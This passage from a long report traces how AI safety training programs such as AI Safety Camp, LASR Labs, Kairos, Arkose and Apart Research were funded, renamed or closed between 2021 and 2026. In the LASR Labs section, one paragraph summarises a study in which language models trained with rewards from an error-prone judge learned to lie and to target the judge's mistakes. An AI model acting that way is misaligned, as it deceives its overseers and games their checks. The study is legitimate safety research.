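Hepburn's own argument goes further: if a fund with no money still rejects weak applications promptly and holds the stronger ones, a delay is evidence that the application is good. If 80% of good projects and 40% of bad ones were delayed, which are again invented figures, a delay would raise the donor's probability that a project is good from 0.7 to about 0.82. Zhang's description of applications waiting between the old standard and the new one is consistent with this. But with part-time managers and nearly 900 applications a year, some must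 have waited only because nobody had got to them, and those delays gave no information about quality.

Hepburn is the only source for the conversation with the donor, who may have been looking for a polite way to say no. But the fund's managers confirmed the most important part of the account, that they had held applications because they lacked cash, without mentioning AI Safety Support. They could easily have told applicants in the spring what they told the public in August. Hepburn pointed out that this might also have helped the fund, since the same donor could have heard about its shortage.

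### Ashgro

Hepburn's next organisation, Ashgro, continued only one of AI Safety Support's services, fiscal sponsorship for AI safety projects. Ashgro is an American public charity, so the projects it sponsors can receive money from almost any donor. Its staff do the accounting, manage grants and expenses, and handle employment. Hepburn is the chief executive.

Unlike free advice and coaching, this service can pay for itself. Ashgro typically charges 5% to 10% of a project's revenue. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Ashgro as the receiving charity for seven projects, with recommended grants totalling about $1.6 million. If all the money arrived, Ashgro's fees from this one funder's round would be roughly $80,000 to $160,000. Hepburn no longer has to persuade a grantmaker each year to fund the organisation itself.

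Nobody took over all of AI Safety Support's other work. The Slack community stayed open while Hepburn looked for a new owner. At the time of the pause, one admirer hoped that AI Safety Quest, a volunteer group, would take on several of the main duties, including giving newcomers someone to talk to. Ashgro is a successor only to the fiscal sponsorship. Its clients already have a project and a grant, so it doesn't directly help the newcomers who would have booked a call with AI Safety Support.

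### AI Safety Camp keeps going without salaries

By the end of 2023 AI Safety Camp had run eight editions, with 74 teams and 251 participants. After FTX collapsed, the organisers froze $255,000 to cover clawback claims, and in June 2023 they had to freeze a year's salary for three staff. This was probably the same money, since three salaries at the $7,000 a month they later budgeted per person come to $252,000 a year. Their operations coordinator left. The camp still had $99,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but only for participants' stipends. Ellen and Linsefors decided to run one more edition as volunteers.

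The organisers had already moved the camp online, and they now relied on a format that needed fewer staff and no famous mentors. Anyone with some research experience could propose a project. The organisers gave feedback on each proposal and accepted it if the plan was reasonable and explained how the work might reduce the danger from AI. The person who proposed the project, called a research lead, then interviewed and chose a team, and worked with it for three months. The organisers no longer had to judge whether people who applied to join a team suited a particular project, which had been their most time-consuming job.

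In January 2024, during the ninth edition, the organisers published *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. The camp had 130 participants working on 26 projects, but the organisers wrote that they had no personal savings left to run it again. One private donor had given €5,000. Five others had offered $7,000 on Manifund, but those pledges would lapse unless the camp raised another $21,000 to reach its minimum. The organisers warned that the camp would be hard to restart if they moved on to other jobs.

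AI Safety Camp needed as little as $58,000 to keep running, nearly all of it to cover two organisers for four months. Its normal budget was $313,000, including $185,000 for stipends.

The camp persuaded Manifund to extend the deadline by two weeks, and donors there eventually gave $65,500. In *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*, Linsefors reported that the ninth edition had 159 participants, the most so far, and two staff, the fewest so far. The new money was just enough to pay both organisers for one more round, but it did not cover the round they had just finished.

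The tenth edition, in early 2025, drew 405 applications for 32 projects, 65% more than the year before. Funding remained insecure. AI Safety Camp sought between $15,000 and $300,000 for the eleventh edition and raised $45,115. It expected to have only about $21,000 left over from earlier camps, which suggests that the $255,000 was still unavailable. Linsefors stepped back to rest, and Robert Kralisch, an independent alignment researcher, took over the technical projects.

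Then the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $200,000 for the camp in its 2025 round, with Ashgro as the receiving charity. Of this, $110,000 was a pledge to match other people's donations. When *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp* came out, the organisers still had no money for stipends. The eleventh edition ran from January to April 2026, and its call for team members, *AI Safety Camp 11*, offered a wide range of projects, including a YouTube channel. By then the organisers were already raising money for the next edition. Manifund's *12th edition of AI Safety Camp* sets the basic cost at $126,000 and asks for up to $180,000 so that the organisers can plan more than a year ahead and hire a third person.

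### Whether the camp deserved the money

The FTX collapse explains why the camp ran out of money in 2023, but not why other funders declined to replace such a small sum, then or later. In the discussion of the organisers' warning, one commenter put the chance that funders had a good reason above 30%. The commenter suggested that the strongest applicants would go to the MATS fellowship, which had become better and more prestigious. The commenter also said that only two of the papers the camp listed dated from after 2021, one in a lesser journal and one at a conference workshop.

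Oliver Habryka, an LTFF manager, gave a more specific reason. He assessed the camp for the fund by looking at its proposed research leads, apparently for the 2023 edition. He was unenthusiastic about nearly all of them and thought they were markedly weaker than in earlier years. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were so few that he recommended against any grant. He still thought well of the fund's grants to earlier camps.

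Linsefors rejected the comparison with MATS. MATS looks for the best people and gives them the best mentors, but there are few such mentors. The camp takes people whom MATS would turn down, and some of them get into MATS afterwards. She argued that anyone who thinks MATS is the only kind of program worth running must believe both that only top talent matters and that selectors never miss any. This goes too far, because a funder can accept that selectors make mistakes and still think that a dollar does more good in a selective program. But she was right that the two programs did not compete for the same mentors, and a part-time online camp could reach people who could not leave a job or a degree for three months.

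The papers are weak evidence either way. Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, noted that the camp had listed only eight papers in its whole history, so the number could not have fallen far. Bushnaq, who donated the €5,000, said the 2022 edition had probably brought him into the field, and he thought four of the six people on his team were alumni. Ellen later counted six alumni at Apollo, including both co-founders.

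That testimony is impressive, but it mostly concerns the camp before its format changed. Habryka claimed that the later camps were worse, and Bushnaq admitted that he had paid little attention to the 2023 edition. The camp's list of follow-up grants is a better reply to Habryka. By 2025, projects begun at its first nine editions had received about $1.4 million. One project from the eighth edition, on policy for high-risk AI, accounts for $594,000 of that, including $200,000 from Open Philanthropy. If this is the edition that Habryka assessed, the fund declined to support the round that produced the camp's best-funded project. He could reply that he predicted about one success among 14 teams, and that grants reflect what funders like rather than how much a project improves safety.

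The organisers also commissioned an assessment from the consultancy Arb Research, whose preliminary estimate was $12,000 to $30,000 for each new AI safety researcher the camp produced. Ellen conceded that readers should take it "with a grain of salt". The main evaluator had no connection with the camp, but one of Arb's staff had taken part in early editions, and the camp lists Arb among the organisations that began in conversations there. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, written by an independent researcher from interviews with participants and mentors, is positive about the program but finds that what it is good for depends on many details.

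Even a sceptic could see value in the $58,000 version. If the true cost of a new researcher were $60,000, twice Arb's upper figure, the camp would need to produce only about one from some 150 participants. The case for the $313,000 version is much weaker, because stipends made up most of the difference. A former participant who had received a stipend thought the camp should have kept the money to pay its organisers, since SPAR, a similar part-time program, filled its places without stipends. The organisers have since limited stipends to people from low-income countries, and offer them only when there is money.

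### The organiser whom some donors avoided

Cost arguments could not settle the dispute about Ellen. He believes that nobody can make an AI with general abilities beyond ours safe, and that its development should stop. He campaigns for this in public. He also criticised Open Philanthropy online for supporting AI companies, and promoted the writings of a collaborator who claims to have shown that control is impossible. Paul Christiano, one of the field's best-known researchers, had dismissed those writings, saying that most scientists would consider them the work of a crank.

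By early 2025 Habryka gave this as his main reason for not supporting the camp. He wrote that he might otherwise have filled the funding gap himself, and guessed that it would be slightly better if the camp closed and someone else started something similar. He had heard several people hesitate to apply because of Ellen. He also thought it mattered who could shape a community's culture, whatever the program's past record.

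Ellen replied that Habryka had broadcast a judgement without saying what it was based on. Habryka answered that people had spent many hours explaining their objections to Ellen. Bushnaq, one of those people, had found the arguments unconvincing and the discussion draining, but still donated. Ellen regretted sharing some of the writings before they were finished, but pointed out that the collaborator had won $170,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and that Anders Sandberg, formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute, took the argument seriously enough to work on it.

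The main question for a donor to the camp is whether Ellen's views affected the projects. He and Linsefors selected projects separately, and she selected most of them. About five projects in each of 2024 and 2025 aimed to stop or pause AI. Linsefors said she would not have rejected any project that Ellen had accepted. His views might have deterred some applicants without her noticing, but applications rose 65% for the tenth edition, so it is unlikely that there were many. The rise cannot show whether a few strong research leads stayed away, and they may matter more than a hundred ordinary applicants.

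Open Philanthropy's reasons are less clear. The former participant who had criticised the stipends suggested that supporting Ellen would be politically impossible for such a prominent funder. The head of the Open Philanthropy team that had evaluated the camp replied that the organisers' part in protests had not influenced the refusal, without saying what had. Ellen said that the camp did not fit the funder's grant programs, which favoured universities and highly selective courses, and that he and Linsefors would not change their research priorities to please it.

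These refusals then discouraged other people. The same former participant had met dozens of people at conferences who admired the camp but thought less of it because it was short of money, without knowing why it was. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, gave $1,000 to the eleventh edition and wrote that he was "quite confused" about why others weren't keener. AI Safety Support had lost its private donor because of a similar inference, that a program other funders decline is probably weak. The inference was partly correct for the camp, because at least one major funder did have objections, but a donor who did not share Habryka's objections was still wrong to count his refusal as separate evidence.

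### Why only one of them survived

Both organisations lost a source that had supplied nearly half their grants, and both had tired organisers. Ellen had burned out during the camp's third edition. He considers the third and fourth editions among the camp's worst, and both ran on very little money. He found it easier to plan in 2021, after funders gave $120,000. Low funding can therefore exhaust organisers, and their work then suffers, which gives funders a reason not to support them. After her experience with AI Safety Support, Linsefors could no longer bear to write grant applications.

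The most important difference was that the camp had two people willing to work without pay through 2023 and early 2024. Linsefors thinks the camp's survival depends on having one person committed for the long term. Without one, she estimates, it would have a 50% chance of closing each year, and so a one in 16 chance of lasting four years. Ellen has been that person since the beginning. He put off Habryka, but he also did the fundraising and stayed when others left, and a funder could not have had the same camp without him.

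AI Safety Camp was also easier to keep running. It took place once a year, and its organisers could cut it down to a few months of their own time while research leads ran the projects. AI Safety Support answered messages, offered calls and coached people all year round, so it had no single event for which an organiser could ask for $28,000 and no deadline for donors.

Public fundraising also helped the camp. It announced publicly that it was out of money and what would happen next, so donors did not have to guess what a funder's silence meant. Some of its alumni now had salaries in the field and could judge the camp from experience. AI Safety Support also had grateful users, but many of them thanked Hepburn only after it closed, too late for money to help.

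The fund that never reached a decision on AI Safety Support may well have preferred it to AI Safety Camp, which one of the fund's managers had recommended against. The camp survived, but it still depends on a few people liking it. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, the six main-track evaluators recommended no money for the camp. Its entire $200,000 came from the Freedom Track, a separate panel of three. One panelist, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, had said publicly that if he were to back a program bringing new people into the field, he would start with this one.

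## 2021 to 2026: programs that continued under a new host, name or purpose

AI Safety Camp nearly closed, but it kept its name and its longest-serving organiser. Six other programs for newcomers changed their host, their name or the kind of people they admitted between 2022 and 2026, and all six are still running. Most of their organisers said what had changed, since they usually had something new to advertise, but some gave the reasons in a sentence or two and some gave none.

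### Leaving a university

The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) began at the University of Cambridge in April 2021 to encourage research on dangers that could wipe out humanity. Students ran its introductory course and worked with full-time staff to run a paid summer research fellowship. Around the end of 2022, the fellowship became a separate nonprofit project, the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), and CERI went back to being a student group.

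The fellowship stayed in Cambridge and offered eight weeks of paid, mentored research with free accommodation. ERA said that a separate organisation could concentrate on improving the fellowship, and that the old name confused people because other groups were called SERI, CHERI, BERI and LERI. A reader thought that dropping "Cambridge" from the name sacrificed prestige. One of the organisers replied that they might later want to run the program in another city.

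The fellowship was already very selective. A commenter, citing an earlier survey, counted 650 applications for 24 places, under 4%, and complained that rejected applicants spent hours on the form and got no feedback. The organisers replied that they had made the 2022 form long on purpose because filling it in helped people explore the field. More than 60% of the 2022 fellows were undergraduates, so the fellowship was still open to beginners.

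Open Philanthropy paid for the move. Its *Existential Risks Alliance Cambridge Fellowship* records a £661,720 grant to ERA and the funder's support for the same fellowship under its old name in March 2022. ERA expected to have supported over 60 fellows by the end of summer 2023, including those from its CERI years.

The MATS fellowship began as SERI MATS, named after the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, and had dropped "SERI" from its name by the winter of 2023–24. It does not seem to have explained the change as fully as ERA did. Newcomers still worked under established researchers. MATS accepted 63 of 429 applicants that winter, about 15%, and about 5% of applicants in summer 2026. Growing interest in AI safety explains the lower rate better than the separation from Stanford does.

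In summer 2024 the safety and governance team of OxAI, an Oxford student society, became an independent organisation, the Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI). OAISI argued that Oxford undergraduates needed a group devoted to AI safety.

These moves resemble the Centre for the Governance of AI's departure from Oxford in 2021, but there is no sign that a quarrel caused them. The organisers had outgrown a student group. Students graduate every few years, and a student society is poorly suited to employing full-time staff.

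### A free course that stayed free

BlueDot Impact also came out of Cambridge, where its founders ran reading groups in 2021. One of them, Jamie Bernardi, had left a job at an audio technology company to work on AI safety. Bernardi says in *Jamie Bernardi since St John's* that reaching the front of the field had taken four years, and "a faster on-ramp was sorely needed". This led to the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, later called AI Safety Fundamentals.

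Participants in AGI Safety Fundamentals read a set of texts each week and discussed them online in small groups. BlueDot Impact's *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals* describes the early 2023 round as eight weeks of reading and discussion followed by a four-week project, at about four hours a week so that people could take it alongside a job or a degree. The same team was running it "under a new project called BlueDot Impact". The one reason BlueDot Impact gave for the new organisation was that the team wanted to work only on courses. Readers were more interested in the name, which a company tracking infectious diseases already used. The team said it had discussed the clash with the company and decided to go ahead with the name.

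The second change came after BlueDot Impact had trained about 3,500 people in 110 countries. *Course website consolidation* announced that it would close its separate websites for AI safety and biosecurity and offer all its courses under its own name. Its organisers said that maintaining several sites split their technical staff, and that many people took courses in both subjects. Past participants kept their materials and certificates. The organisers also stressed that the courses had always had the same owner, so this was a change of name.

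By 2026, according to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, more than 10,000 people had taken the courses, which are still free and online. The organisation had raised $71 million and moved its headquarters to San Francisco, and it planned to grow from 20 staff to 50 within a year.

Far more people can therefore take the course than in 2021, and it is free. The founding team had also run a free course on alternative proteins (substitutes for meat and other animal products), but BlueDot no longer lists it because the organisers narrowed their subject to AI and biosecurity. The founders moved from Cambridge to London in 2023. Newcomers in Cambridge could still study the same curriculum in introductory reading groups run by Cambridge AI Safety Hub, a local group founded in September 2022.

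BlueDot still selects people, but now mostly after the course. It has given $12.6 million in grants to people changing career or starting projects, and it runs programs in person. Both require choosing whom to support, much more than an online course does. A beginner with four hours a week can still start, but getting money from BlueDot to go further depends on its staff's opinion of the applicant, and staff have watched some applicants through a whole course.

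### From AI Safety Hub Labs to LASR Labs

AI Safety Hub Labs changed much more for its participants. In the summer of 2023 it gave early-career researchers 12 weeks to write a paper in a team of three to five, with an experienced supervisor. They could work part-time or full-time, and AI Safety Hub did not pay them, "due to funding constraints".

The five teams had 22 members, and some of their results were good for beginners. One team trained language models using rewards from a judge that made systematic mistakes. The models learned to lie, and the larger ones needed to see fewer of the judge's errors before they learned to target the cases it got wrong. Another team compared 17 ways of stating a goal for a reinforcement learning system and worked out which could express tasks that others could not. Four of the five teams eventually had papers accepted by a workshop or conference.

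By the spring of 2024 the program had become London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs. In its first call for applicants, LASR Labs wrote that it was "previously run as AI Safety Hub Labs" but did not explain the new name. The program still lasted 12 weeks, with small teams working under a supervisor and producing a paper at the end, but it now sought a different kind of participant. Participants had to work full-time and in person at the London Initiative for Safe AI, pass a technical test, and be looking to join a technical safety team within a year. The organisers expected successful applicants to have a few years in industry, a relevant PhD under way, or similar experience. They especially recommended the program to people who liked empirical projects, which made it less suitable for theorists than the 2023 version.

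Two Open Philanthropy grant notices show the same shift. *AI Safety Hub Safety Labs* describes a £37,359 grant to match students with mentors, and *LASR Labs Fellowship Program* describes a £230,010 grant to help people move into full-time careers in AI safety. Grant notices usually paraphrase the applicant's proposal, so these do not show whether the funder asked for more experienced people or the organisers chose them.

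Of the 22 people in the 2023 cohort, three had joined the British government's AI Safety Institute by spring 2024 and one had joined the OpenAI team that tests models for dangerous capabilities. That is a high rate for an unpaid program after about eight months, so it would have been natural for the organisers to select more people like those four.

The summer 2024 round was probably the hardest to afford, because it required full-time work in London and paid only for travel and for weekday lunches and dinners. In October 2024, Robertson (2024) advertised the next round on a mailing list for women in machine learning, with £11,000 for 13 weeks. For the round starting in January 2027, LASR Labs offers £15,000, flights, food and help with visas, whereas the 2024 participants had to arrange their own visas. People without savings, or without the right to work in Britain, therefore have a much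 better chance of taking part now than in 2023 or 2024, but those who can spare only evenings and weekends have no chance.

The competition has also grown. Joe Hardie, co-director of Arcadia Impact, the London nonprofit that runs LASR, told the Field Building Blog that about 500 people had applied for one recent round. He said most participants already had some experience and understood AI safety fairly well, and many had taken courses such as AGI Safety Fundamentals. LASR still admits some undergraduates, but they now compete with engineers who have spent a decade at Google. LASR reports that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but that rate should be high for a program that mainly selects people who are nearly ready for such jobs.

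Arcadia replaced part of what beginners had lost. Its Impact Research Groups give students in London a mentor and a small research project that takes a few hours a week for eight weeks during term. About 40 people took part in one round, most of them undergraduates. Only two of the five subjects are AI governance and technical AI safety. Someone outside London who might have joined AI Safety Hub Labs part-time would need another program, most likely SPAR or AI Safety Camp.

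### A new name for an old fellowship

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) is a three-month fellowship that pairs researchers from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and economics with AI safety mentors. Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* still used the full name for grants of $1,686,290 in April 2025. By the time it was recruiting for 2026, the organisation had changed its name to Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), but the fellowship was still called PIBBSS.

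PrincInt did not explain the name change in its call for applicants, but the most likely reason is that the old name no longer fitted. The call advertises two-year research posts on the mathematical foundations of interpretability at the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto. Some of that work borrows methods from physics, and none of it has much to do with biological or social systems. The old name described the fellowship well but the wider organisation badly.

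PIBBSS changed its leadership before its name. In 2024 its head handed over to two colleagues, one of whom had led its operations for about two years. PIBBSS's *New Executive Team and Board* says the team had been preparing for this "for a while". Fellows were also becoming more senior, and PIBBSS credited this with more complete research in its 2024 round. The organisation has since added a winter fellowship in Cape Town, scheduled for November 2026 to February 2027. The renaming itself does not seem to have hurt applicants. If the fellowship has become harder for junior people to enter, the cause is the growing seniority of the fellows, which began before the renaming.

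### Open Philanthropy hands over its student groups

Kairos, a nonprofit founded in mid-2024, began by taking over two existing programs. The first was SPAR, a part-time remote program, originally run by students, in which newcomers spend three months on a project with a mentor. The second was the Fieldbuilder Support Program, which the Centre for Effective Altruism had run to advise students organising AI safety groups at universities. Kairos described itself as the new institutional home of both and said it wanted to strengthen the early stages of the route into the field. It first ran SPAR in spring 2025, according to *Apply to be a mentor in SPAR!* (agucova, 2024).

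In July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed its program for funding university groups and passed most of the AI safety groups to Kairos. It had already passed the effective altruism groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism. Open Philanthropy said that it generally preferred to move its small grants elsewhere, and that organisers benefited from more active support than it had been able to give. It added that "this doesn't reflect any change in our thinking about their value".

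The funder's later actions support its statement, though a funder that wanted to drop a program quietly might have said the same. Kairos announced in 2026 that the same funder, by then called Coefficient Giving, had given it $50 million for two years. Small grants take a lot of staff time per dollar, so handing them to a group that could also mentor the students solved a problem for a funder with too few staff.

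The new scheme, the Pathfinder Fellowship, changed the funding procedure more than the amounts. Covarrubias and Topaz (2025), in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, promised similar standards and funding levels. Each group starts with $500 and then agrees a budget with a mentor. Groups without a legal entity receive their money through fiscal sponsorship by BERI, a charity that handles administration for research groups. Organisers get a payment card with a spending limit, because a grant paid into a personal bank account might raise tax questions.

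New organisers gained the most, because the money now comes with mentoring. Experienced organisers can apply for a grant without it. Pathfinder's clearest limit is that graduate students can apply for a stipend for their time but undergraduates have no comparable option, so an undergraduate who needs a paid job will find it harder to run a group. Kairos said that overall funding would not change, so undergraduates may have lost such pay before the transfer.

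Kairos reports that Pathfinder has grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100. Some of that growth must come from groups that Open Philanthropy already funded. SPAR has also grown. It offered more than 80 projects in autumn 2025 and expected over 200 participants. In spring 2026 it had more than 130 projects and had added biosecurity. Later that year it received 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months before, and expected to accept well over 500 people.

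SPAR has become larger and harder to get into. It accepted about 20% of applicants in autumn 2025, and accepting 500 of 6,000 would lower that to about 8%. Kairos says many of the additional applications were weak, so a good applicant's chances may have fallen by less. The move to Kairos probably didn't cause the lower rate, because without the extra places Kairos created, the same 6,000 people would have had a much lower chance of getting in.

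Kairos identified around 80 people who took full-time jobs in AI safety after its programs. It had an AI agent search for former participants, then checked each one by hand. The count is probably too low, since searches miss people. The 80 are a small fraction of the hundreds who have taken part, many of whom are still students. Kairos acknowledges that some of the 80 would have found such jobs anyway.

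One organisation, Kairos, now decides which student groups get most of this funding and runs the largest part-time research program. It is also testing Talent Commons, a database that would let employers and other programs share information about applicants. People can see their own records and opt out, but an applicant whom Kairos misjudges might still be disadvantaged in several places. That could not have happened when students ran SPAR and Open Philanthropy funded the groups.

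### What made a move possible

Open Philanthropy supported ERA, PIBBSS and the Labs program before and after they changed. It had also prepared Kairos for the transfer. In October 2024, it granted Kairos $886,285 for mentoring and workshops for AI safety groups, nine months before Kairos took over their funding, according to a copy of the grant notice in Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project — AI Safety University Group Support*. Moving a program is much less risky when a funder that knows its record is willing to support the new organization.

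That can't be the whole explanation, because AI Safety Hub Labs moved with very little money. After its unpaid summer of 2023, it was still advertising for supervisors and organisers for the next year. Its first round under the new name paid no stipends, and the larger stipends came later. It survived because somebody was willing to organise that first round.

Keeping a legal body did not save JJ Hepburn's advising service at AI Safety Support. The organisation's charity was still offering stipends to MATS scholars the winter after the service closed, but the service found no new organiser. In July 2023, when Hepburn announced the pause, the Cambridge AI Safety Hub was also losing its only full-time organiser, Hannah Erlebach. The hub continued after she left. It had advertised the job while it was still operating, and told applicants to ask Open Philanthropy for the salary by 21 July. Erlebach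 was leaving to work on other things and could look for a successor, whereas Hepburn's service had already become inactive.

It also helped that fellowships and courses run in rounds, so CERI and SPAR could change hands between cohorts without interrupting anyone's project.

Redwood's machine learning bootcamp (MLAB) is the best counterexample to the idea that programs ended only for lack of resources. It ended even though Redwood had a legal entity, a rich funder and a tested curriculum. If Redwood had given ARENA's organisers the MLAB name and a grant, MLAB would probably count as a program that changed hosts, and students would have taken much the same course as they did at ARENA.

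People who want to keep a program alive therefore need a successor who will do the work, and they need to ask before they are too tired or busy to hand it over. Money matters most after that, and much of it comes from one funder, Open Philanthropy. Hardie praised Open Philanthropy but said the obvious danger for Arcadia is that the funder's priorities might change or it might pull out. Arcadia would like other funders but has found them hard to get.

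## 2024 to 2026: Arkose and other programs that funders turned down

Entry programs kept running out of money after 2023, although Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, was giving far more than before. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The funder was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, and its commitments in August 2026 alone slightly exceeded those for all of 2025. A general shortage of money therefore can't explain why a small program closed in 2025.

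### Where the new money went

Those totals combine training with research and security. Individual grants suggest that money for training grew too, but that most of it went to a few organisations. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Global Catastrophic Risks"* lists ten successive grants from March to June 2025, totalling $37.1 million. BlueDot Impact, which runs the large free online courses, received $25.6 million (69%). FAR.AI, a research organisation that also does field-building, received $6.65 million. The other eight recipients shared $4.8 million, and only PIBBSS among them got more than $1 million.

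A few donors also supplied most of the money. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving provided roughly 70% of all AI safety philanthropy in 2025. It made 226 grants that year, averaging about $1.8 million. The bulletin's forecasts for 2026 are about $350 million through Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, and slightly less from the Survival and Flourishing Fund than in 2025.

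Coefficient Giving attributes its choices to a lack of staff time. According to the bulletin, 70 people work on AI safety there, so giving away $1 billion means about $14 million for each of them, including those who don't make grants. A $200,000 grant may take nearly as long to investigate as a $2 million one. The funder has shortened its investigations but has also moved towards larger grants, including $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution. It expects "to keep saying no to many proposals, even good ones".

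By contrast, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) argues for small grants. In 2019 the funder gave $250,000 to a student side project that later became MATS, whose first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. The letter concedes that helping to create new grantees takes far more work per dollar at first, and competes with existing grantees for scarce staff time.

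### Arkose's calls

Arkose, a small nonprofit, looked for professors, research engineers and other experienced machine learning professionals who were new to AI safety, a group most entry programs miss. Its staff invited 200 to 500 of them a week to book a call, and 2.3% responded. Arkose held calls with 311 people between December 2023 and June 2025. Of these, 179 came through emails to people with papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine learning conferences.

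The average call lasted 37 minutes. The adviser outlined catastrophic risks from AI, discussed which research directions suited the person's expertise, and suggested jobs, grants or training. Arkose could also introduce people to 41 experts in the field. After the call, 114 participants set goals, and Arkose's staff checked on their progress. Only 4% of participants had a second or third call.

Arkose's main evidence was a feedback form. Of the 311 people who took a call, 52% filled it in immediately afterwards, and 78% of those (about 126 people) said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. The share of all 311 who were helped would be 41% if the call helped none of those who didn't answer, and 88% if it helped all of them. People who enjoyed a conversation are more likely to fill in a form about it, so the lower figure is probably closer to the truth.

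People also filled in the form too early for it to measure what they did. Someone who has just had a friendly talk with an adviser may expect to move faster, then not do so after returning to a full-time job. "Accelerated" could mean a week or a year, and nobody can be sure what they would have done without the call. Arkose wrote in an appeal shortly before it closed that bringing a senior researcher's involvement forward by one to three months would be a great outcome. That is a reasonable standard, but the form did not ask for a number of months.

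A second form, sent six months later, suited the question better. Arkose published a graph of the steps people reported taking and described those steps as concrete and varied. When a reader asked about career changes and published research, the organiser replied that concern for participants' privacy made it hard to share specific successes. In the appeal, Arkose had offered interested donors summaries of calls with particularly high or low impact, which suggests it was not trying to hide its failures. But outsiders could not tell how many of the 311 now worked on AI safety.

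### Why Arkose closed

Arkose needed $200,000, which together with its remaining funds would have paid for another year and, by its own forecast, 300 to 800 more calls. It had been holding about 200 a year, so even the low end of the forecast required a 50% increase. If the calls sped up the involvement of 41% of participants, the grant would have come to between $600 and $1,600 for each of those people, not counting the money Arkose already had. That is good value if even a few of them moved into safety research, but poor value if most only read a few more papers.

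Over the previous year, Arkose had applied to every major funder of AI safety field-building and several minor ones. Several funders said it fell just short of their standard. After a commenter suggested Manifund, Arkose posted a project there, but too few donors came forward. Its organisers decided to close it rather than "massively change" their work to please funders who had given them little or no feedback.

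When a reader asked why the funders had declined, the organiser suggested they might have worried that a bad introduction to AI safety would make senior people less interested in it. The organiser called this "just a guess" and expected that several factors had mattered.

The guess has some merit. For every person who responded, more than 40 received an email and did nothing, and no survey includes them. Arkose explained on Manifund that the first email was "only very coarsely personalised", for example by whether the recipient worked in a university or a company. A clumsy email to a student does little harm, but a professor who dismisses the subject may also discourage a whole laboratory. Still, a funder who thought the outreach was harmful would probably not have called it close to the standard. That description is more typical of a funder who thinks a project is good but can't show that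 it beats the alternatives.

Arkose would almost certainly have continued if a donor had provided the $200,000 it was asking for, since it already had plans for spending it. Lack of money was the immediate cause of its closure, but the underlying cause was the funders' judgement. The largest funder was not short of cash in 2025, unlike the LTFF when it kept AI Safety Support waiting. No one has reported exhaustion or a quarrel at Arkose. In its last post, Arkose encouraged other people to try the same kind of outreach.

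Funders sometimes ease the end of support for an existing grantee with an exit grant, a final payment that gives the organisation time to find other money or wind down. Open Philanthropy made one to the Center for AI Safety that covered about a year of its operations. The 2025 list includes another to Non-Trivial, which has run fellowships for teenagers. That grant was $916,374, more than four times what Arkose needed to survive. Good Ventures gives no reason for the exit in its entry, and an exit grant does not mean that the recipient closed.

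### Apart Research

Apart Research nearly stopped at about the same time. It runs weekend hackathons in which teams around the world try out research ideas. The best teams move to the Studio, a program lasting about a month, and some go on to a part-time remote fellowship lasting several months. In mid-2025 Apart Research asked donors for $954,800, a year's budget with eight full-time staff, because its existing funding would run out in June. The request was 40% more than the roughly $680,000 it had raised in the previous 12 months. With $238,700 it could continue for three months, and with $120,000 it would have to cut staff and every program.

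One donor asked publicly why such an established group had no reserve, and a leader of Apart replied in *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*. The LTFF had rejected an application that Apart had been confident about. Apart said the proposal was the second-highest-rated of those its evaluator was handling, but the fund couldn't afford a grant of that size. The fund has not confirmed this, but the explanation is plausible given how little it gave away in 2025. Apart also said that Open Philanthropy had engaged with its applications less than it had hoped.

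The reply is most convincing on Apart's own mistakes. The organisation had planned its growth on the assumption that its funding would keep rising as it had from 2022 to 2024, but the rise stopped. It had not kept track of how short of money its funders were, and had assumed that faster progress in AI would bring more donations. It spent too little time in San Francisco and London, where it could have answered grantmakers' doubts in person. Apart also said that grants for specific research projects were fairly easy to get, but that for general field-building it depended mostly on Open Philanthropy, the LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

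Apart survived, but was smaller than it had budgeted for. During the campaign, its co-founder Esben Kran became chairman and interim chief executive and was to find a successor, while also building a for-profit company called Seldon. Apart Research described Seldon as a sister organisation and said that it was reorganising its own work. *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI safety talent* (JaimeRV, 2025) reports that Apart had about four full-time staff by November, half the number in the appeal. The post, itself a request for donations, does not give the total that the summer campaign raised.

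Apart's hackathons grew, while its more expensive programs seem to have stalled. Apart reported over 3,500 hackathon participants in the appeal and over 5,000 in November, including more than 1,000 at a single event held with BlueDot. The number of people who had been through the Studio rose only from 40 to 45. Both documents gave a total of 105 fellows, although Apart may not have updated that figure. A hackathon for 300 people cost about $12,500, or roughly $40 each, while one fellow cost about $5,000. Apart could therefore let more people try AI safety research for a weekend, but it could not support all the qualified applicants who wanted to continue.

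### Astra's two-year gap

The Astra Fellowship may have stopped for a different reason, since nobody has shown that money was the cause. Constellation, the shared office in Berkeley where Redwood held its bootcamps, ran the first round in the winter of 2023–24. Fellows spent two to three months on a project with an experienced adviser. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support Astra Fellowship* records $617,000 for the participants, paid through AI Safety Support, the charity whose advising service JJ Hepburn had paused the summer before.

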